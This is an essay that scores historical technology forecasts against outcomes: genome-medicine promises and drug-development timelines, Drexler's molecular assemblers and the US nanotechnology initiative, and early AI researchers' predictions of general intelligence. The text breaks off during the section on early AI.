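In *Has the revolution arrived?* (*Nature*, 2010), Collins reviewed six of his own predictions for 2010, taken from an old slide, and judged that all had come true, with some caveats. Predictive tests existed for a dozen conditions, and Congress had banned genetic discrimination in 2008, though only in health insurance and employment. But most of the six predictions were about what would be available rather than whether people would be healthier, and one, that access to genetic medicine would remain unequal, was very likely to come true. In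 the same article, Collins called the consequences for clinical medicine "modest" and conceded that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care.

Wade reached a harsher verdict two months later. He reported that a team led by Nina Paynter in Boston had tested 101 genetic variants (places where people's DNA differs) that earlier studies had linked to heart disease. The variants were useless for predicting the disease in 19,000 women followed for 12 years. Asking about family history worked better. Wade concluded that a decade of work had left geneticists "almost back to square one" in their search for the causes of common illnesses.

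Cure Alzheimer's Fund's *Real progress IS being made* (2010) replied that the promises may have been too optimistic about timing, but that Wade was too pessimistic about the science. Collins told Big Think that nobody who understood how discoveries reach the clinic could have promised to overturn medicine in a year or two, and that he hoped he never had. The record supports him, since his shortest deadline was ten years. In *A genome story* (2010), he cited a "First Law of Technology", which holds that people overestimate short-term effects and underestimate long-term ones. He expected a growing list of health benefits over "one or two decades—or however long it takes", which leaves no date by which the prediction could be judged wrong.

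John's case has held up worst. In *Promises, promises, and precision medicine*, Joyner and Paneth (2019) noted that geneticists had found no gene that multiplies the risk of lung cancer by six. Smoking multiplies the risk by 20 to 100, depending on the type of tumour, so John already had a much better reason to stop smoking. A pooled analysis of 18 studies also found that telling people about their genetic risks does not change their behaviour. Researchers have also tested tailoring drug treatment to patients' genes, but trials of genetic testing to set the dose of warfarin, a common blood thinner, showed no benefit.

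### Sequencing became cheap faster than almost anything else

According to Collins, the cost of sequencing fell about 14,000-fold between 1999 and 2009, which means it halved roughly every nine months. A technology that doubled its performance every two years, as computer chips did for decades, would have improved 32-fold over the same period. Collins predicted in 2010 that sequencing a genome would cost less than $1,000 within three to five years. Philippidis reports in *Researchers Cite Progress and Potholes on the Road to Revolutionizing Medicine* that it cost just under that by 2015.

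The price has kept falling, although the figures in circulation cover different things:

| Date | Price of a genome | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $400–500 million | Estimates for the first finished genome |
| 2001 | Over $95 million | Estimated production cost |
| 2022 | $525 | Estimated production cost |
| August 2026 | $599 | Retail price with a report for the customer |
| October 2026 | $60 | Manufacturer's list price for sequencing |

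The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which Collins used to run, publishes the official series of sequencing costs for 2001 to 2022. DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs* gives the first and last values, which imply that the cost fell about 180,000-fold in 21 years. NHGRI's *Cost Categories* explains that the figures include staff, machines and overheads but not interpreting the results. Since 2008 the figures have also been for a slightly easier job, because later teams could line up their fragments against the sequence that the Human Genome Project had produced, while the first team had to assemble a genome from scratch.

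The $60 figure comes from *Whole genome sequencing* (Ultima Genomics, 2026), published by a company that makes sequencing machines. It is based on list prices for four of the company's wafers, the discs on which its machines read DNA, so a laboratory would presumably also have to pay for staff and equipment. Customers pay far more than $60. Human Longevity, which Venter co-founded, charges $599 to sequence a genome and explain it (Human Longevity, 2026). Free sequencing from Ultima might lower that price by about a tenth.

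### Why knowing the variants predicted so little

In 2000 many geneticists hoped that a few common variants would explain most of the inherited risk of each common disease. They reasoned that evolution should have removed variants that harm children, but that variants that cause trouble only in old age could have become widespread. In 2002 the NIH started the HapMap, a $138 million project to catalogue common variants. Researchers then ran genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of thousands of patients with that of healthy people at hundreds of thousands of places.

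These studies found many variants, but nearly all had small effects. Suppose 100 in every 1,000 people without a certain variant get a disease, compared with 110 in every 1,000 people with it. A large enough study can detect that difference with confidence, but knowing that a patient has the variant is of almost no use to a doctor, because 890 of every 1,000 carriers will never get the disease.

Adding up many variants helps less than one might expect. Suppose there are 100 variants, each carried by half the population and multiplying the risk by 1.1 (these numbers are invented too). Someone with all 100 would have a very high risk, but almost nobody would inherit them all by chance. Most people would carry between 40 and 60. Only about one person in 35 would carry 60 or more, and someone with exactly 60 would have about 2.6 times the risk of someone with 50. That difference is worth knowing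 about, but it is much smaller than the effect of smoking on lung cancer.

Researchers now calculate such totals, called polygenic risk scores, from thousands or millions of variants. Amit Khera and colleagues reported in 2018 that 8% of people had inherited at least three times the usual risk of coronary heart disease. Joyner and Paneth argue that a score must improve on what doctors already know from age, blood pressure, cholesterol and family history, and that for heart disease it adds little. Both claims can be right, because a score may identify high-risk people whom an ordinary check-up would also have found.

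Scientists had also badly misjudged how the genome is organised. Collins spoke of about 80,000 human genes in 1999, and Venter of about 50,000 in 2000. By 2010 the count was about 21,000, hardly more than in a roundworm. Much of the difference between people and worms seems to lie in how cells switch genes on and off. Many of the variants linked to disease affect this switching, which researchers understood much less well than the genes.

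### From a variant to a drug

An association between a genetic variant and a disease shows where to look for a cause. People inherit DNA in long blocks, so a variant that is more common among patients may have no effect and only sit near one that contributes to the disease. Researchers first have to find the variant responsible, then the gene it affects, then the type of cell in which the gene matters. They also have to learn whether the disease results from too much or too little of the gene's product.

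In 2010, the geneticists Jon McClellan and Mary-Claire King suspected that many of the associations were not real. Wade quotes Eric Lander, a leader of the HapMap, who thought about 850 sites linked to common diseases had vindicated the approach. Larger studies have since confirmed most of the main findings, so Lander was closer to the truth. But he also said there was "no way to know" whether treatments would follow.

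Even a well-understood gene may not lead to a drug. Chemists cannot make useful drugs against most proteins, and blocking a protein is generally easier than restoring a missing one. A drug that works in animals often fails in people. According to *Advancing drug discovery using the power of the human genome*, 51% of mid-stage trials between 2005 and 2015 missed their main goal, although every drug that enters human trials has already shown some sign of working in the laboratory.

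Small genetic effects are much less of a problem for finding drugs than for predicting disease. Common variants in the gene *HMGCR* have a small effect on the protein it makes and change people's cholesterol only slightly, but statins lower cholesterol a great deal by blocking most of that protein's activity. A genetic study can therefore identify an excellent drug target even if it is useless for predicting patients' health.

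### The bottleneck formula

Collins spent about ten years looking for the gene behind cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that clogs the lungs, and found it with colleagues in 1989. At the White House in 2000, he said that a young researcher with the new database could do the same work in a couple of weeks. Venter claimed that a search that had taken him a decade would now take 15 seconds.

How much such a gain helps patients depends on how much of the total time the faster step used to take:

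speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

Here s is the step's share of the original time, and k is how many times faster the step becomes. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The calculation for nuclear fuel is similar, since free uranium could save customers no more than the share of their bill that paid for fuel.

A new drug takes roughly 12 to 15 years to reach the market, according to *Shared etiology of Mendelian and complex disease supports drug discovery*. Suppose it takes 12, of which discovery takes 4, so that s is one third:

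| Discovery becomes | Discovery takes | The whole path takes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 2 years | 10 years | 1.2 |
| 10 times faster | 5 months | 8.4 years | 1.43 |
| 260 times faster | 6 days | 8 years | 1.5 |
| Instant | No time | 8 years | 1.5 |

Nearly all the benefit of faster discovery comes from the first tenfold gain. After that, even enormous improvements in discovery save only a few months, because the other steps still take eight years. To make the whole path ten times faster, researchers would have to speed up steps that together take at least 90% of the time.

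Cystic fibrosis fits the formula well. American regulators approved the first drug that corrects the faulty protein in 2012, but it suited only about 4% of patients. In October 2019, about 40 years after the search for the gene began, they approved a drug combination that helps about 90%. If the search had taken two weeks, getting to that approval would still have taken about 30 years, a speed-up of 1.33 times.

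Drugs based on other genetic discoveries have also taken a long time. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) cites a mean delay of 13 years from a genetic association to the first trial of a drug based on it, and 21 years from the association to approval. The first success of a genome-wide association study, a variant linked to a common form of blindness, came in 2005, so a drug based on it would arrive in 2026 if it took the average time. The true average may be longer, because the figure leaves out slower drugs that are still in development. But newer drugs may take less time, because work on some of the drugs in the average began when laboratories had much poorer tools.

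The formula assumes that nobody can skip a step, but researchers could with crizotinib, a lung cancer drug. In 2007 Japanese researchers discovered a genetic change that drives some lung tumours. Crizotinib happened to block the protein involved, and doctors were already testing it in people for another reason. Regulators approved it for patients with this change in 2011, only four years after the discovery. It suits about 5% of people with lung cancer, as Collins noted while it was still in trials.

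### More drugs without a shorter wait

A long path does not have to mean few new drugs. Companies can work on many at once, so the yearly number of approvals depends on how many drugs enter trials and how many of those succeed:

approvals per year = drugs entering trials per year × success rate

If 100 drugs enter trials each year and 10% succeed, regulators will eventually approve ten a year. They will approve 20 if companies test 200 drugs, or if companies still test 100 but choose better ones, so that 20% succeed. Neither change makes a single drug arrive sooner, and the extra approvals begin only when the first of the additional or better-chosen drugs completes its trials. Somebody who needs a treatment within five years gains nothing, but over several decades the gain could be very large.

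Genetics seems to help mainly by improving the choice of drug targets. Minikel and colleagues checked 29,476 pairings of a drug target and a disease against databases of genetic associations. A drug was 2.6 times as likely to get from its first human trial to the market when genetic evidence linked its target to the disease. The ratio was highest, at 3.7, for genes that cause inherited diseases on their own. It was still above 2 for genes found in genome-wide association studies, and variants with small effects were as useful as those with large ones.

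Companies have barely used this advantage, at least by the strict definition in that study. Only 4.8% of the combinations in active trials had genetic support, about the same as among those that companies had abandoned. If the share rose from 5% to 50% and the advantage stayed at 2.6, an overall success rate of 10% would rise to about 17%. The effect on costs might be smaller. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* quotes an estimate that raising the share from 15% to 50% would cut direct research costs per approved drug by 22%, give or take 13 percentage points.

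These calculations assume that genetics will help companies choose drugs as much as it seems to have helped in the past. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* points out that the evidence is retrospective. In most cases researchers discovered the genetic link after the company had started work on the drug, so the studies show that good targets tend to have genetic support, but not that looking for it improved results. The figures also depend on how genetic support is defined. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* reports that about 60% of the drugs approved in the decade before 2022 had it, which must reflect a much looser definition.

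The figure of 2.6 also applies only to drugs that have reached trials. It is a poor guide to the chance that a newly discovered gene will lead to one. Minikel and colleagues give the example of type 2 diabetes, where recent studies raised the number of associated genes from 217 to 862. Of the 645 new genes, two were targets of drugs already on the market. Genetic evidence is therefore a good reason to prefer one drug in trials to another, but a company looking for a new drug still has hundreds of possible starting points.

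### The case against precision medicine, and the replies

Joyner and Paneth also argued that the assumptions behind precision medicine, the attempt to tailor care to each patient's genome, were unsound. Nearly two decades after the first predictions, they found no effect of the Human Genome Project on life expectancy or any other measure of public health. They thought the NIH had neglected obesity, opioid addiction and pollution in favour of genomics. Their later article for the news site STAT, *Precision medicine's rosy predictions haven't come true* (2019), called for fewer promises and more debate.

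In the editorial *Precision medicine* (2019), published in the same issue of the journal as the original criticism, Antony Rosen and Scott Zeger defended a broader version of the idea, in which doctors would use many kinds of measurement to divide patients into groups that need different care. They work at Johns Hopkins University, and Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Experts Know What Will Make Precision Medicine Successful* (2019) summarises their view that the field was too focused on a narrow set of molecular data. In taking that view, they accepted a good part of the criticism. Collins did not concede much when he wrote *Precision Medicine in 2030* (2021) with Joshua Denny, who runs a large NIH study of genes and health. They wrote that precision medicine would "continue to transform healthcare in the coming decade".

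Life expectancy is a poor test of treatments for rare diseases. About 40,000 Americans have cystic fibrosis, and if new drugs gave each of them 30 more years, average US life expectancy would rise by little more than a day. But Clinton and Collins had talked about diabetes, heart disease and cancer. If treatment of those diseases had been transformed, national statistics should show it by now. Cancer deaths have fallen a good deal, though mostly for reasons unrelated to the genome.

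Joyner and Paneth were also unlucky with their timing. In early 2019 they wrote that the new cystic fibrosis drugs had modest effects at a huge cost. A much more effective combination arrived that October, though it is also extremely expensive.

The PCSK9 drugs are the strongest example for a common disease. The PCSK9 protein makes the liver worse at removing harmful cholesterol from the blood. In 2003 French researchers found mutations in its gene in families with very high cholesterol. A group in Texas then found that healthy people whose copies of the gene did not work had low cholesterol and few heart attacks. Companies developed antibodies that block the protein, and regulators approved two of them in 2015, the year that Wade's version of Collins's prediction implies.

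Early results suggested that one of these drugs, evolocumab, halved the risk of death, heart attacks and other serious heart problems. A trial of more than 27,000 patients, published in 2017, found a 15% reduction in a similar set of outcomes over about two years. That is a useful but modest improvement for people who already take statins. Joyner and Paneth accept that genetics led to these drugs but stress that the clue came from a few unusual families, not from scanning thousands of ordinary patients.

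That objection does not apply to Casgevy, a treatment for sickle-cell disease, in which faulty haemoglobin bends red blood cells out of shape and causes severe pain and early death. Scientists have known the exact fault in the protein since 1957, so the Human Genome Project added nothing about the cause. But genome-wide association studies did help around 2007, by finding that variants in a different gene, *BCL11A*, affect how much fetal haemoglobin adults make. Babies largely stop making this form after birth, and sickle-cell patients who keep making it as adults have milder disease.

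Casgevy, made by Vertex and CRISPR Therapeutics, uses gene editing to disable the switch that keeps *BCL11A* active in blood-forming cells, so the patient starts making fetal haemoglobin again. In the main trial, 29 of 31 patients had no severe pain crisis for at least a year. British and American regulators approved the treatment in late 2023, about 16 years after the genetic discovery and 66 years after scientists identified the fault.

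Casgevy costs $2.2 million per patient in the United States. Doctors have to collect the patient's stem cells, send them away for editing and destroy the remaining bone marrow with chemotherapy before they return the edited cells. The chemotherapy can cause infertility, and patients spend weeks in hospital. By the end of September 2025, Vertex had reported only 39 patients treated since the launch, including some with a related blood disease. About 100,000 Americans have sickle-cell disease, and perhaps 16,000 have it severely enough to qualify. Treating those 16,000 at the list price would cost about $35 billion. Most of the world's patients live in African countries, where few hospitals could offer the treatment at any price.

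## Nanotechnology delivered something other than what was first promised

"Nanotechnology" has had two quite different meanings since the 1980s, and much of the argument over whether the field delivered what was promised comes from people using the word differently.

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler made the word "nanotechnology" popular with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He used it to mean building products with tiny machines, called assemblers, that would put molecules in place one at a time. He has said that he introduced the term, although the Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi had used it in 1974 for very precise machining. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, summarises the book as predicting that assemblers could build anything without pollution, give people something close to immortality and help them settle the solar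 system. Drexler also warned that assemblers able to copy themselves could threaten life on Earth.

Governments funded a broader range of work than Drexler's original goal. When the American programme began in 2000, Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia joins national charge into 21st century nanotechnology revolution* defined nanotechnology as making structures between 1 and 100 nanometres in size. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a human hair is roughly 100,000 nanometres wide. The National Research Council's *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002) called nanotechnology "simply science and engineering carried out on the nanometer scale". By that definition, a sunscreen with small enough particles counts as nanotechnology. Drexler eventually stopped using the word and renamed his goal "molecular manufacturing".

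### How an assembler would work

Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and let random motion bring them together. Drexler proposed holding each reactive molecule on a mechanical arm and pressing it against the exact spot where it should bond, a method he calls mechanosynthesis. In one of his designs, the arm carries a small group of atoms containing carbon and presses it against a strained double bond on the workpiece, where it attaches. The arm then twists 90 degrees to break one of the two bonds between it and the group, and pulls away to break the other. Molecules would meet only where an arm brought them, so most unwanted reactions would never start.

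Smaller robotic arms can also work faster. At a given speed, an arm takes a millionth of the time to cross a millionth of the distance, so Drexler argues that machinery shrunk by a factor of a million would produce a million times as much for its weight. If a factory robot handles its own weight in parts once a day, one a million times smaller would do so about twelve times a second.

A single arm would still be too slow to be useful. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so an arm placing a million atoms a second, roughly the rate Drexler expected, would need 1.6 billion years to make a gram. Making it in an hour would take about 14 trillion arms. Engineers could never build that many one by one, so Drexler wanted machines that could copy themselves. Starting with one arm, 44 doublings would produce enough.

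### The argument with Smalley

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules. He had become interested in nanotechnology by reading Drexler's book, and he campaigned for government funding of the field. But when *Scientific American* published his article on Drexler's robots in 2001, its answer to how soon they would arrive was "never", according to the reference list in an open letter by Drexler.

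Smalley made two objections in that article. He argued that, to control a reaction, an assembler would need to hold all the atoms around the reaction site. Its "fingers" would be too fat to fit, because they are made of atoms too, and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. Atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, and enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that make proteins) do precise chemistry without gripping each atom.

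In the exchange that Baum introduced in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley used the comparison with enzymes to argue against Drexler's assemblers. Enzymes need water, he wrote, and nothing that works in water can make steel or a silicon crystal. An assembler that worked without water would need chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler replied that his proposed factories would contain no enzymes, and that chemists already make diamond and semiconductors from gases. He added that if a mechanical arm pushed two molecules together and they gave the wrong product, engineers could choose different molecules or a different product.

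Smalley agreed that pushing molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

The finger objections were weak because they were aimed at a machine Drexler had not proposed, but the last objection was much stronger. Drexler supported his answer with calculations from his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, but they could not show how long the list was, and his suggestion of choosing another product implied that assemblers could not make everything. By 2003 he had already moved some way from the machines of 1986 and was describing a desktop factory with conveyors and computers but no roaming robots.

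Both men were arguing about more than chemistry. Drexler thought that a country that failed to develop molecular manufacturing would in effect disarm itself. Smalley feared that frightening stories would weaken public support for the field, and told Drexler that he and the people around him had "scared our children".

### What the National Research Council concluded

Two days after the exchange appeared, a new American law called for a study of whether manufacturers could use molecular self-assembly. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves without anyone placing them, as water does when it freezes into crystals. The committee behind the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) found that self-assembly worked for materials and for moderately complex devices. It would not work for very complex ones, because simple self-assembly has no way to correct mistakes:

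share of products without a fault = (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the chance of an error at each step and n is the number of steps. If p is one in a million, a product that takes a million steps comes out perfect 37% of the time, and one that takes ten million steps comes out perfect about 0.005% of the time.

The committee also considered Drexler's proposal and neither endorsed it nor ruled it out. His theory used accepted science, but the tools it required did not exist, and nobody could reliably predict how fast or accurate such machines might become. The committee compared such work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and to studies of space elevators. A rocket put the first satellite into orbit 54 years after that paper, but nobody has built a space elevator. The committee also weakened Smalley's argument about water by pointing out that the proteins that make oxygen in photosynthesis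 do not work in a watery solution.

The National Academies report recommended funding experiments to test the theory of molecular manufacturing. Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, put that recommendation in the title of *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*.

As of 2026, nobody has demonstrated an assembler. The closest work builds on an experiment the committee described, in which Australian researchers put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal. They used the tip of a scanning microscope to remove hydrogen atoms from the surface, leaving gaps where phosphorus could enter. In 2025, Silicon Quantum Computing, a company that grew out of this research, reported a quantum processor built around nine phosphorus atoms, with 11 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. This is manufacturing with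 atomic precision, but the phosphorus arrives as a gas instead of being placed by an arm.

On the day the exchange was published, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2003) predicted in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* that molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty and disease by the 2020s. A few years of that decade remain, but a nine-atom processor falls far short of what he described.

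### Clinton's three examples

In January 2000, President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which coordinates research by several federal agencies, at the California Institute of Technology. He proposed raising the agencies' combined nanotechnology budget from $270 million to $497 million. Total funding had reached almost $20 billion by the 2014 budget request, according to EPTA's *Nanomanufacturing*.

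Clinton (2000), in *Remarks on Science and Technology Investments*, asked his audience to imagine three results. The White House's *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000), a fact sheet issued the same day, described similar goals but sometimes worded them in ways that are much easier to satisfy.

| Clinton's wording | Fact sheet's wording | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Materials ten times as strong as steel at a small fraction of the weight | The same, for lighter vehicles | Reached in single nanotubes, but not in vehicles |
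| All the information in the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube | Multi-terabit memory, with a thousand times the storage per unit of surface | Reached for the text of the books, but not for everything the library holds |
| Detecting tumours only a few cells in size | Detecting cancerous cells with nanoengineered contrast agents for MRI scans | Clinton's version missed; the fact sheet's was partly true already |

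Clinton said that some of the goals might take 20 years or more, and the fact sheet said that "many" might. These were programme goals with no deadline, so missing them by January 2020 would not have broken a promise.

Whether Clinton's prediction about strong materials came true depends on which steel and which material one compares. Carbon nanotubes are one-atom-thick sheets of carbon rolled into tubes, and the best single tubes are more than ten times as strong as even very strong steel wire. Fibres spun from many nanotubes are far weaker because the tubes slide past one another. The best ordinary carbon fibre was already about ten times as strong as common structural steel in 2000, so on a generous reading Clinton was predicting something that already existed.

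Storage has done better, and a memory card the size of a fingernail can now hold two terabytes, or 16 terabits. A stack of twelve is about the size of a sugar cube and holds 24 terabytes. Common estimates put the text of all the library's books at 10 to 20 terabytes, though its digital collections, which include images and recordings, take up more than 20,000. Manufacturers achieved much of the gain by stacking memory cells in hundreds of layers, not only by shrinking them.

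Tumour detection is furthest behind. A tumour one centimetre across can contain up to a billion cells, and a three-millimetre tumour that shows up on a scan still has millions. Blood tests can sometimes find cancers too small for a scan, but not cancers of only a few cells. The fact sheet's goal was far easier, since American regulators had approved iron oxide nanoparticles in 1996 to make liver tumours stand out on MRI scans.

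The fact sheet also listed making products "from the bottom-up" out of atoms and molecules, which sounds much like Drexler's proposal. A 2004 essay in The New Atlantis argued that politicians thought they were paying for this, and that stain-free trousers would not have won the same support. The essay offers no vote count, but Clinton did quote the physicist Richard Feynman's question about arranging atoms one by one, and Drexler cited Feynman as his inspiration.

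### What arrived

Chips are the most widespread product with nanoscale parts. In 2006 the newest factories made wires about 90 nanometres wide. The National Research Council calculated that if the smallest dimension kept halving every five years, factories would reach the scale of atoms in about 40 years. At that rate, wires would be 5 to 6 nanometres wide in 2026, but the narrowest wires on the most advanced chips are roughly 10 to 12. Manufacturers sell these chips as "2-nanometre", a label that no longer refers to the size of any part.

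Quantum dots are crystals a few nanometres across whose colour depends on their size, with smaller dots giving bluer light. Television makers have used them since 2013 to produce purer colours, and three of their pioneers shared the 2023 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The prizewinning research was done between the early 1980s and 1993, before the NNI existed, so the NNI deserves some credit for later improvements but none for the discovery.

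The most valuable product so far may be the lipid nanoparticle, a ball of fatty molecules about 100 nanometres across. Messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries a cell's instructions for making proteins, breaks down quickly in the body and cannot easily enter cells by itself. Manufacturers mix it with four kinds of lipid, and the particles form around it by self-assembly. One lipid helps the mRNA escape into the cell once the particle is inside, and another stops the particles from clumping together. Regulators first approved a drug carried in lipid nanoparticles in 2018, so the technology was already available when companies developed COVID-19 vaccines in under a year. The 2000 fact sheet had mentioned gene and drug delivery, and this part of the official promise came true on a very large scale.

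### The trillion-dollar forecast

In 2000 a workshop held by the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal research agency, estimated that nanotechnology would be worth more than $1 trillion a year worldwide by 2015. Mihail Roco, the NSF official who had proposed the NNI to the White House, restated the forecast in *Broader societal issues of nanotechnology* (2003), applying it to products in which nanotechnology "will play a key role".

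The NSF declared the target met two years early. According to its notice, preserved in Lab Manager's *Market report on emerging nanotechnology now available*, sales of "nano-enabled products" rose from $339 billion in 2010 to more than $1 trillion in 2013. The figures came from a study by the consultancy Lux Research. Bergeson & Campbell's *NSF Announces Availability of Market Report on Emerging Nanotechnology* (2014) notes that the NSF and the NNI's coordination office funded the study, so the forecasters helped pay for the assessment of their own forecast.

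"Nano-enabled" is a looser test than "key role", because it can take in the full price of anything with a nanoscale part. Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* gives two examples from market reports of the time. A $100 dose of a drug containing 10 cents' worth of nanomaterial counted as $100, and a car counted in full if one component contained nanoparticles. Narrower definitions give totals that are smaller by a factor of 40 or more:

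| What the forecast counts | Year | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Whole products, including those with chips (Nanowerk, quoting Cientifica) | 2015 | $2.95 trillion |
| Whole products, without semiconductors (same source) | 2015 | $1.5 trillion |
| Nanomaterials, tools and devices (Nanowerk) | 2015 | $26 billion |
| Basic nanomaterials (Assembly) | 2014 | $13 billion |

The $26 billion figure comes from a later report by Nanowerk (2010), which called it "a lot more honest". Assembly's *Nanotech frontiers next 10 years will see huge growth for nanotech* took the $13 billion figure from Lux, which also forecast $2.6 trillion for whole products in 2014, 200 times as much.

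Counting only materials, however, understates nanotechnology's contribution. Lux's Matthew Nordan argued that the economic effect would come from how people used nanomaterials, and a phone is worth more than the silicon in its chips. A better measure would be what buyers pay for the improvement. If a coating with $5 of nanoparticles makes a $30,000 car worth $50 more, nanotechnology has contributed $50.

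Computer chips make Roco's forecast hard to judge. Phones and computers cannot work without them, so nanotechnology plays a key role in these products, and their sales alone could supply much of the trillion dollars. But chipmakers had been shrinking their circuits for decades before the NNI. Lux's first count, for 2004, totaled $158 billion. The National Research Council reported that established technologies such as chips made up 92% of that total, but its committee could not verify the figures. The forecast may well have come true as Roco worded it, but a count of nano-enabled products cannot establish that, and much of the money would have been spent without any new technology.

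### Scoring by the original wording

Because "nanotechnology" acquired a wider meaning, people can correctly say that its promise was kept or broken, depending on which meaning they use. An NSF official can point to a trillion dollars of sales, while a reader of *Engines of Creation* can point out that the assemblers it described don't exist.

The fairest rule is to judge a promise by its original wording, with the meaning the words had then, and to decide what would count as success before looking at the results. Anything that already existed when the promise was made should not count. If someone later widens the definition, the wider version is a new promise, dated from the change. Under this rule, the vaccines do not count toward Drexler's prediction, and the lack of assemblers does not count against Clinton's three examples. Drexler set no date in his exchange with Smalley, so his prediction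 remains unfulfilled rather than false. A working assembler would refute Smalley's "never", but no number of years without one would prove it.

The original wording of a prediction can be too loose to settle whether it came true. In 2006 the National Research Council reported Roco's expectation that products made of "molecular nanosystems", in which each molecule has its own structure and role, would appear around 2015. A vaccine particle with four kinds of lipid, each doing a different job, arguably fits that description, though it came five years late. But Roco also expected researchers to be designing molecular machines by then, and the vaccine particle is hard to call a machine because it has no moving parts.

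## Early AI researchers predicted general intelligence from narrow successes

The first researchers in artificial intelligence had working programs when they made their predictions, whereas Eric Drexler had no assembler when he predicted what assemblers would do. A summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field under that name in 1956, and by the end of that year computers could prove simple theorems in logic and play a fair game of draughts. Several people who wrote or studied such programs expected machines to match most of human thought within ten to thirty years.

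### The forecasts

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, made the most definite forecasts in a speech he wrote with Allen Newell. He gave it in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, at a banquet for specialists in operations research, which uses mathematics to improve decisions in business and government. They published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints its four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would also discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics considered to have considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs "or of qualitative statements".

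That last prediction looks almost impossible to get wrong only because the reprint cuts it short. Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the full wording in a chapter on Simon: "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs."

Simon also said that some machines could already think, learn and create. He predicted, without giving a date, that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. The mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to apply such words to machines without defining them.

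I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, expected much more. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he described a machine that could design a better machine, after which science would advance far faster than it ever had. Medicine would make "giant strides every month". He guessed that this would happen in 1978 and cost between $50 million and $5 billion.

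Good added that his expectations might be wrong, and that people might have to settle for machines that were very useful for finding information but wrote uninspired poetry. He also kept revising his predicted date. According to Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, Good's guess in 1959 was about 1979, and by 1970 it was 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1962 and 1970, his predicted date became 16 years later.

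Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" and few "compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines. If a generation is 30 years, he expected this by 1997.

### Two quotations that need their context

People often quote Simon's statement in a 1960 essay that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI, because Simon went on to list work in which people would keep a comparative advantage, including manual work on rough ground, some unfamiliar kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services.

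But comparative advantage depends on relative productivity. Suppose a machine can process 100 invoices or dig 2 holes in an hour, while a person can process one invoice or dig one hole. The machine is better at both. But it leaves 50 invoices unprocessed for each hole it digs, while the person leaves only one, so the person should do the digging. Simon could therefore believe that machines would be able to do every job and that people would still have work. The context makes his statement less alarming for workers, but his prediction about machines is just as strong.

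Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, argues that Simon's predictions about the division of labour held up remarkably well. People did keep the jobs on Simon's list, but in 1980 this was often because machines could not do them at all, not for the reason he gave.

The other quotation may be invented. In November 1970, *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. It quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being, and that its powers would be "incalculable" a few months after it reached genius level.

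Minsky denied having said this and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey could travel around the Moon for months without instructions, though it could barely get down a straight corridor.

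Minsky later said that around 1970 he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no such statement from Minsky before 1981, though McCarthy was giving a similar range by 1972. Neither fact establishes what Minsky told Darrach. Minsky's own 1967 forecast was hardly cautious, but because he published it himself, it is much better evidence of what he believed than Darrach's report.

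### From chess to everything else

Simon was generalising from a small sample, and he warned his audience that examples of successful programs were "still very few". One that he had written with Newell and Cliff Shaw searched for proofs of theorems. Others could distinguish the letter O from the letter A, design small electric motors or compose counterpoint in the style of Palestrina.

These programs impressed people partly because they could surprise their programmers. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) notes that Arthur Samuel's draughts program learned to play as well as a good county player, far better than Samuel himself. In another case, described by Good, a computer proved that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles by comparing the triangle with its own mirror image. The programmers had not expected such a neat proof, although the Greek mathematician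 Pappus had used the same idea about 1,600 years earlier.

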